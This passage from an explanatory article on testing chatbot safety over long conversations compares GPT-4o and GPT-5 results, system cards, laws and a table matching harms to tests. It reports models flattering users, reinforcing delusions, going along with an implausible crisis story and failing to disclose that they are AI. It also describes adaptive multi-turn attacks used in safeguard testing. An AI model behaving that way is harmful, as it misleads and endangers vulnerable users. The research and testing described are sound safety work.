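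GPT-4o's harmful behaviour, such as flattery or support for a delusion, was nearly twice as frequent and intense through the developer interface as on the website. The model also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which showed somewhat more harmful behaviour on the website. Researchers therefore cannot apply a standard correction to results from the developer interface.

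Results from the same interface can also change over time. In August 2025, tests of GPT-5 through the developer interface found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective. In October, tests with the same 14 opening messages found about ten times as much protective behaviour as harmful. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, so a published safety score may describe a version that is no longer available.

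The timing of referrals to help also matters, and an average over the whole conversation would hide it. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end, when the user's beliefs were likely most extreme.

The study is small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately about individual kinds of behaviour (a correlation of 0.41). The simulated user could also be implausible. In one conversation it agreed to call a crisis line, then continued chatting from an ambulance and a hospital, and GPT-5 went along with this.

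A product can be safer than the model underneath it, so both need testing. Anthropic found that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company says it largely dealt with the problem on claude.ai by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Another business that builds a companion chatbot on the same model writes its own system prompt, so its users might not get the same protection.

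### What companies publish and what laws require

AI companies describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic gives separate results for single-turn and multi-turn tests. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a set of multi-turn tests on election integrity. Opus 5 produced fewer failed or borderline responses on these tests than Opus 4.8.

In October 2025, OpenAI also added test conversations, scored by AI models, on mental health and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intention, but the whole conversation can. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a safeguard that carries warning signs over from earlier conversations, and reports clear gains over its previous models.

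The same report describes two tests of how well a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards. One uses a fixed list of hostile prompts. In the other, an automated attacker changes tactics over several turns in response to the model's answers. The model passes only if it withholds dangerous help in all of a given number of attacks. This standard suits weapons, where a single failure may be enough to cause harm.

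These results are hard to compare across companies because each company writes its own prompts and criteria, and OpenAI builds its tests from cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also runs most of the tests without the additional safeguards in its products, so the results reflect the model alone rather than what a ChatGPT user would experience.

So far, the law has regulated what chatbots do more than how companies test them over long conversations. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also provide a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. The reminder addresses the risk of long use, but it is based on time rather than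 on what the chatbot has written, and the law as signed does not require multi-turn testing.

A test of replies alone could not show whether a company complies with such a law, because a banner on the screen can tell users that they are talking to a machine. The replies themselves often don't tell them. In tests by Huang and colleagues, even Grok 4.7 failed to disclose that it was an AI in 53% of the checks involving users who seemed to be treating it as a person.

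The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating tests. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate their most advanced models for serious risks, including large-scale harmful manipulation. The methods it lists include question sets, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of human uplift. Companies can choose among these methods, and the code sets no minimum length for a test conversation. British proposals in early 2026 concerned which chatbots should fall under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, not how to test them.

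### Matching the test to the harm

A sensible programme would start with the simplest test that could reveal a given failure and use more elaborate tests only where simpler ones cannot. A model that gives dangerous instructions in its first reply needs no further testing to show that it is unsafe, but one that refuses should next be tested with a persistent simulated user. For harms that are changes in a person, such as a new belief or growing dependence, tests without human participants can only look for model behaviour that might cause the change.

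| Harm | Least costly test that could detect it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions in one reply | Single-turn test | Whether the user could carry them out |
| Dangerous information gained through persistence | Simulated user who adapts to refusals | Whether real attackers are more skilful |
| Practical skill with weapons | Trial with novices, some of whom get a written guide instead of a chatbot | How much experts would gain |
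| Political persuasion | Trial comparing a dialogue, a static message and no message | Whether people would choose to have the conversation |
| Phishing emails | Single-turn test of whether the model writes them | How many recipients would be deceived |
| Romance scams | Simulated target over several days | How much money real people would lose |
| Failure to notice suicide risk that emerges gradually | Replay of a fixed history | Whether the chatbot would have helped earlier |
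| Reinforcement of an existing delusion | Replay of a fixed history | Whether the chatbot would have started the spiral |
| Affirmation of extremist beliefs | Simulated user whose views harden or soften in response | Whether a real person's beliefs or actions would change |
| Emotional dependence | Trial lasting weeks or months | Rare and severe cases |
| A threat made in an earlier conversation | Linked conversations in the finished product, with memory switched on | Whether the user would come back under another account |
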